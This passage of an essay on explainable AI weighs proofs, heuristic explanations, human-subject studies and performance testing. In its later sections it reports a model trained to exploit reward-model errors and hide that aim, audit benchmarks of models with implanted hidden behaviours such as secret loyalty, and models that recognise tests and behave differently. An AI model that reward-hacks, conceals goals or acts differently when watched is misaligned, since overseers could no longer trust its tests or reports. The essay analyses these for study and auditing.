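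This lets researchers compare explanations without asking people whether they are clear. A better explanation leads to a shorter proof, or to a guarantee closer to the network's true accuracy. Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on 151 trained networks. They found that shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and that explanations more faithful to the network gave tighter guarantees.

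They also found a serious obstacle. Any explanation leaves small errors with no apparent pattern, and a proof has to allow for the worst case. For example, 100 errors of size 0.01 would mostly cancel if their directions were random, typically totaling about 0.1. But the proof has to assume that they all point the same way and total 1, so its guarantee can become useless as errors accumulate.

The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies the theory of AI safety, wants to avoid this by replacing proofs with heuristic explanations, which treat quantities as unrelated unless the explanation identifies a connection. Suppose a network gives a dangerous output only if two conditions hold, and each holds for one input in 1,000. If they are treated as unrelated, the estimate is one in a million. If someone points out that the second holds in a tenth of the cases where the first does, the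 estimate rises to one in 10,000. New information like this can't overturn a proof, but a proof may be impossible to find.

Jacob Hilton, who works at the center, proposed in 2024 that such explanations be compared by how much surprise they leave:

total surprise = surprise in the explanation + surprise left in the behaviour

Suppose a network answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions correctly. If we had no explanation and expected it to guess, each right answer would carry one bit of surprise, 1,000 bits in all. An explanation that takes 200 bits to state and makes each right answer 95 per cent likely leaves about 74 bits of surprise, for a total of 274. Another that takes 400 bits and makes each right answer 99 per cent likely leaves about 14, for a total of 414. The second explanation is more accurate, but its extra 200 bits reduce the surprise by only 60 bits. CORELS makes the same kind of trade-off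 when it penalizes each rule.

A computer could use a good explanation of this kind to estimate the risk of failures too rare to appear in testing. It could also monitor a running network and raise an alarm when an output didn't arise in the usual way. If the car's network normally reported pedestrians because of features for heads and legs, the monitor could alert a person when the network reported one for some other reason. But if the network had relied on painted crossings throughout its training, the monitor would not raise an alarm, because that would be the usual way.

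Identifying and understanding internal mechanisms is still mostly a research programme. Gross and colleagues studied tiny networks with a simple task. In 2024, Gabriel Wu and Hilton compared ways of estimating the probability of rare outputs in small language models. Methods that searched for inputs likely to cause the output did better than methods that modelled the network's internal activity, though both beat ordinary random testing.

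Even if these methods worked on large networks, our applicant couldn't contest the bank's refusal with an explanation that only a computer could read. Such an explanation might be more useful to the regulator, who could ask the bank to prove that changing an applicant's recorded race would alter its network's decision in fewer than one case in 10,000, and then have a program check the proof.

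## What explanations add to testing

Most explanations of AI outputs are for people, and the usual reason to want one is to help someone do something better, such as catch a mistake or repair a network. Researchers can test whether explanations help by giving them to some people, giving others only the system's output and perhaps its record of accuracy, and comparing how well the two groups do.

They seldom check. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched a research database and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 had phrases such as "human evaluation" or "user feedback" in their titles or abstracts. The researchers went through those papers and counted 128 that had tested an explanation method on people, which is 0.7 per cent of the total. (A news article from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where they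 work, gives the number as 126, and reports that they had expected 30 or 40 per cent.)

The true share is probably higher, because the search would have missed an abstract that mentioned only a "user study", and the researchers didn't read the 18,001 papers that didn't match. An earlier review they cite found that about one in five of 300 papers had tested with users. But even among the 237 relevant papers that did match, 109 hadn't tested anything on people. Of those that had, 13 didn't report how many people took part, and many asked little more than whether people found the system explainable.

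### Readable models and large mistakes

Rudin's readable models have an advantage in such experiments because the model is its own explanation, so the explanation can't misdescribe it. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people use readable models better than opaque ones. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model that added a fixed amount for each bathroom, each square foot and so on. Some people saw these amounts, while others saw only the predictions. The model used either two features or eight, but both versions gave the same rounded prediction for all but one of the apartments. Any difference in people's behaviour therefore came almost entirely from how the researchers presented the model.

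In the first experiment, people guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate. Those who saw the workings of the two-feature model were the best at guessing its predictions. But they followed its predictions no more closely than other people followed those of the eight-feature model with its workings hidden, although on average everyone would have done better by copying the model.

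The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so its prediction was far too high. People who could see that figure corrected the prediction less than people who couldn't. The second experiment, which scaled prices down to typical American levels, found the same result.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra numbers distracted people from the apartment's odd layout. In the third experiment, people wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and those who then saw its workings corrected its mistakes better than their counterparts in the first two experiments. In the fourth, some people saw a note pointing out the unusual apartments, and for them the disadvantage of seeing the model's workings almost disappeared.

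These results are stronger evidence against displaying a model's workings next to every prediction than against readable models. Someone who studied the model before using it could have worked out from the $350,000 figure that it would overprice apartments with too many bathrooms. The doctors in Pittsburgh found the asthma rule in a similar way, by reading the model before anyone used it on patients. The participants were also members of the public, and an estate agent might have noticed the excess bathrooms anyway.

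### Advice that is sometimes wrong

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that in all the earlier experiments that had favoured explanations, the AI was better at the task than the people it advised. For example, people judging whether hotel reviews were fake were right 51 per cent of the time alone and 75 per cent with an AI's help, but the AI alone was right 87 per cent of the time. In a task like this, anything that persuades people to follow the AI will look useful.

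The researchers therefore chose tasks at which people and the AI were about equally good. People decided whether reviews of beers and books were positive, or answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. They recruited 1,626 people and showed some only the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, which for the reviews meant highlighted words that had influenced the answer.

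On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82 per cent of the time and the AI 84 per cent. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence scored 89 per cent, and those who also saw an explanation scored 88 per cent. The results were similar for the other tasks, with no significant benefit from explanations.

Explanations made so little difference because they tended to raise people's accuracy when the AI was right and lower it when the AI was wrong. On the book reviews, however, explaining the AI's answer raised accuracy by about 5 per cent even when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most people could spot those mistakes themselves. Bansal and colleagues also tried showing evidence for the alternative answer whenever the AI was unsure. People agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly.

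Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. To compare different tasks, they measured each difference in performance as

*g* = (average with AI help − average of the comparison group) / standard deviation

with a correction for small samples. People with AI help did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23). Whether the AI explained its answers made no significant difference.

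Who was better at the task mattered much more. When people were better than the AI, the combination did better than either alone (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). In one experiment on identifying birds, people alone were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and people with the AI's help 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to overrule the AI. If so, explanations often fail because the people who most need them are the least able to tell whether they are good.

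### Explanations from language models

Most of the systems in these experiments produced a label or a number. Language models write explanations in sentences, which may contain facts and arguments that help people answer the question themselves. These explanations could therefore be more useful, even if they don't describe how the model reached its answer.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated their analysis for generative AI, using 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI help again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53). Only 171 results included a test of the AI alone, and in those, people with AI help again did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (*g* = −0.35). But this time people gained more from AI help when the AI gave an explanation (*p* = 0.002).

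Explanations could have this effect by persuading people to accept more of the AI's advice, without helping them recognise bad advice. A person who is right 70 per cent of the time will usually do better by accepting more advice from an AI that is right 90 per cent of the time, even if she accepts wrong advice as readily as right advice. Vaccaro and colleagues report the link with explanations only for gains over people working alone, which persuasion by itself could produce. They also describe this part of the analysis as exploratory, and experiments with explanations may have differed from the others in other ways. AI agents found the papers and extracted the results, with only small checks by the researchers.

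To find out whether people can tell good advice from bad, an experiment has to include plenty of both. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave 125 people who had finished high school problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The problems were too hard for most of them to solve, but they knew enough science to follow an explanation. Each person judged whether a language model's answers to eight problems were right, and half of those answers were wrong. There were 25 people in each of five groups:

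| What people saw with the answer | Right answers they accepted | Wrong answers they accepted | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| A summary of the chain of thought | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| The full chain of thought | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| An argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% | 60% |

(The figures for wrong answers follow from the other two columns, because half of the answers were wrong.)

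Palod and colleagues' figures don't clearly support their conclusion that chains of thought and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them, and that only arguments both for and against an answer help. The full chain of thought made people accept 15 percentage points more of the right answers and only 2 points more of the wrong ones, so it seems to have informed them somewhat. It also led to as many correct judgements as the two-sided arguments. The two-sided arguments look better at keeping people from accepting wrong answers. But each group made only about 200 judgements, so differences of less than ten points in the last column could easily be due to chance.

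Experts are also open to persuasion. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 doctors answered medical questions with and without a language model, which raised their accuracy from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. Some of the model's answers came with a supporting source. When a doctor was wrong and the model was right, the doctor adopted the model's answer 34 per cent of the time without a source and 77 per cent of the time with one. When the doctor was right and the model was wrong, the doctor resisted the model's answer 92 per cent of the time without a source and 35 per cent of the time with one.

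A source justifies an answer but doesn't explain how the model produced it, so this isn't direct evidence about explanations of the model. The doctors also judged for themselves whether a source supported the answer, and those who already believed the answer may have been more likely to say it did. Still, the difference is very large, and it suggests that seeing a reason can make people much more likely to accept a wrong answer.

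### Developers and auditors

People who build or audit AI systems have more time and training than the participants in most of these experiments. They are also trying to find out what is wrong with a system, whereas the participants were deciding whether to accept one of its answers.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested whether auditors could find a fault that nobody had described to them. They trained a language model to exploit errors in the automated scoring that developers use to train such models, and to conceal this aim. For example, the model learned from invented documents that scoring systems give higher scores to recipes with chocolate, so it added chocolate to dishes where it didn't belong. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing about the aim. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data discovered the aim, but the fourth, which could only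 put questions to the model, did not.

The successful teams used several methods, including sparse autoencoders, but they could also search the training data, which contained many of the invented documents. So the exercise shows that more access helped, but not how much looking inside the model contributed. The comparison also depends on a single team's failure.

*AuditBench* (2026) compares methods on a larger scale. It consists of 56 language models, each with one of 14 implanted behaviours, such as flattering users or being secretly loyal to a particular country. Asking the models directly doesn't reveal these behaviours. An AI agent investigates the models with different sets of tools, and its success rate with each set measures how useful that set is.

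Tools that look inside the models sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that only prompt them from outside, especially those that used other language models to write many different prompts. This counts against the view that auditors need to understand mechanisms, although a trained researcher might get more out of the internal tools than an AI agent does. *AuditBench* also reports that models that learned their behaviour from invented documents were easier to audit than those that learned it from demonstrations. The model in Anthropic's exercise learned partly from such documents, so it may have been one of the easier cases.

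### The case for certifying performance

If explanations often fail to improve people's decisions, and auditors can find many hidden faults by asking the right questions, it may be better to put the effort into testing. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) proposes something like this, which makes Hinton's call to regulate AI by its performance more specific. Qualified experts would certify AI systems by checking the systems' predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes, without having to explain why the systems made them.

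Afroogh and colleagues separate trust, which is a feeling of confidence, from reliance, which a system can earn by performing well. An explanation can increase trust without making the system any more reliable, as the doctors' experience with sources suggests. They also reject surrogates, with an argument much like Rudin's dilemma, but they draw a different conclusion from it. She would replace the network, while their proposal allows people to keep using it if it passes the tests. (They leave inherently interpretable models out of their discussion, and they support research on mechanisms as a technical study of models.)

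Tests also provide something that explanations rarely do, which is a number with a known margin of error. Suppose the car's network misses a pedestrian with probability *p* each time it meets one. The chance that it meets *n* pedestrians without missing any is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

If the car missed one pedestrian in 10,000, its chance of passing 30,000 fair tests without a miss would be about 5 per cent. So if it passes them all, its maker can be 95 per cent confident that it misses fewer than one pedestrian in 10,000. The engineer's discovery that the painted crossing mattered doesn't give her any such limit on how often the car misses.

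This is a strong case for requiring tests and a good reason not to accept explanations in their place, but it is a weaker case against explanations. Some people's misuse of explanations doesn't show that nobody can use them well. Cinà and colleagues point out that many researchers misunderstand *p*-values, which is a reason to train researchers better rather than to abandon statistical tests.

More importantly, the calculation assumes that the test cases are a fair sample of what the car will meet on the road. If most of the 30,000 pedestrians were on painted crossings, the car could pass the test by recognising the crossings, and its maker would have precisely measured its ability to detect crossings rather than pedestrians. More varied tests would expose the fault, but the engineer has to know what to vary, and she would learn that from the explanation. Similarly, Cinà and colleagues suggest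 that explanations of a medical AI system could help researchers decide which patient characteristics to balance between the groups in a clinical trial.

### Systems that recognise tests

The calculation also assumes that a system behaves the same way in a test as in use. This is usually a safe assumption for the bank's network, which computes the same output for the same application whoever submits it, but a language model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

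In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues found that leading language models could distinguish records of tests from records of ordinary use much better than chance, though not as well as people could. Recognising a test sometimes changes how a model behaves. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored perfectly on Anthropic's tests for misaligned behaviour until researchers suppressed a pattern of activity associated with being tested. More tests of the same kind would not have revealed the problem.

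Defenders of testing can reply that developers need better tests. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise emissions tests and limit their emissions fully only during those tests, and researchers first noticed the discrepancy by measuring emissions on the road. The developers of a language model could likewise build tests from real requests or monitor the model in ordinary use. This should work for faults that are common and not too harmful. But if a model might, on rare occasions, do something disastrous, developers won't want to wait for the disaster to discover the fault, and a realistic test for it may be hard to build.

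Looking inside a model helps researchers judge whether the original result will hold outside the test, which further testing can't easily do. Anthropic's researchers still had to run a test to see what the model did after they had suppressed the pattern. However, suppressing a pattern could disturb the model in other ways and cause the bad behaviour by accident. Researchers can check for this by suppressing unrelated patterns to the same degree and comparing the results.

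### Which purposes need an explanation

Someone deciding whether a system is accurate enough for a familiar job in stable conditions mainly needs tests. So does a regulator who already suspects a particular kind of discrimination.

The applicant can't learn from tests of the bank's overall accuracy what would have changed the decision about her. The bank can find this out by running altered versions of her application through its network, so for her purpose an explanation is itself the result of a small test. None of the experiments above measured whether such explanations help people contest a decision or get a different one next time. Those experiments studied people deciding whether to take an AI's advice, so their disappointing results don't transfer directly to her.

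A doctor deciding whether to accept a piece of advice needs to know how often the system is right, but that won't tell her whether it is right this time. An explanation that only argues for the advice may make her worse at catching mistakes. The experiments give some support to asking for her judgement first, warning her about unusual cases, and showing her evidence on both sides. None of these requires an account of the system's internal steps.

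Our engineer needs a different kind of explanation, because she has to find and repair faults that nobody has thought to test for. If a readable model can perform the task, she can look for faults by reading it. Otherwise, she can query the network in many different ways, look for features that shouldn't matter, and intervene on them. She will have to test the network again after any repair, since fixing one fault can cause another.

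If a language model may recognise tests, an auditor has to test what it does and also needs evidence from inside the model about whether it was responding to the task or to being watched.
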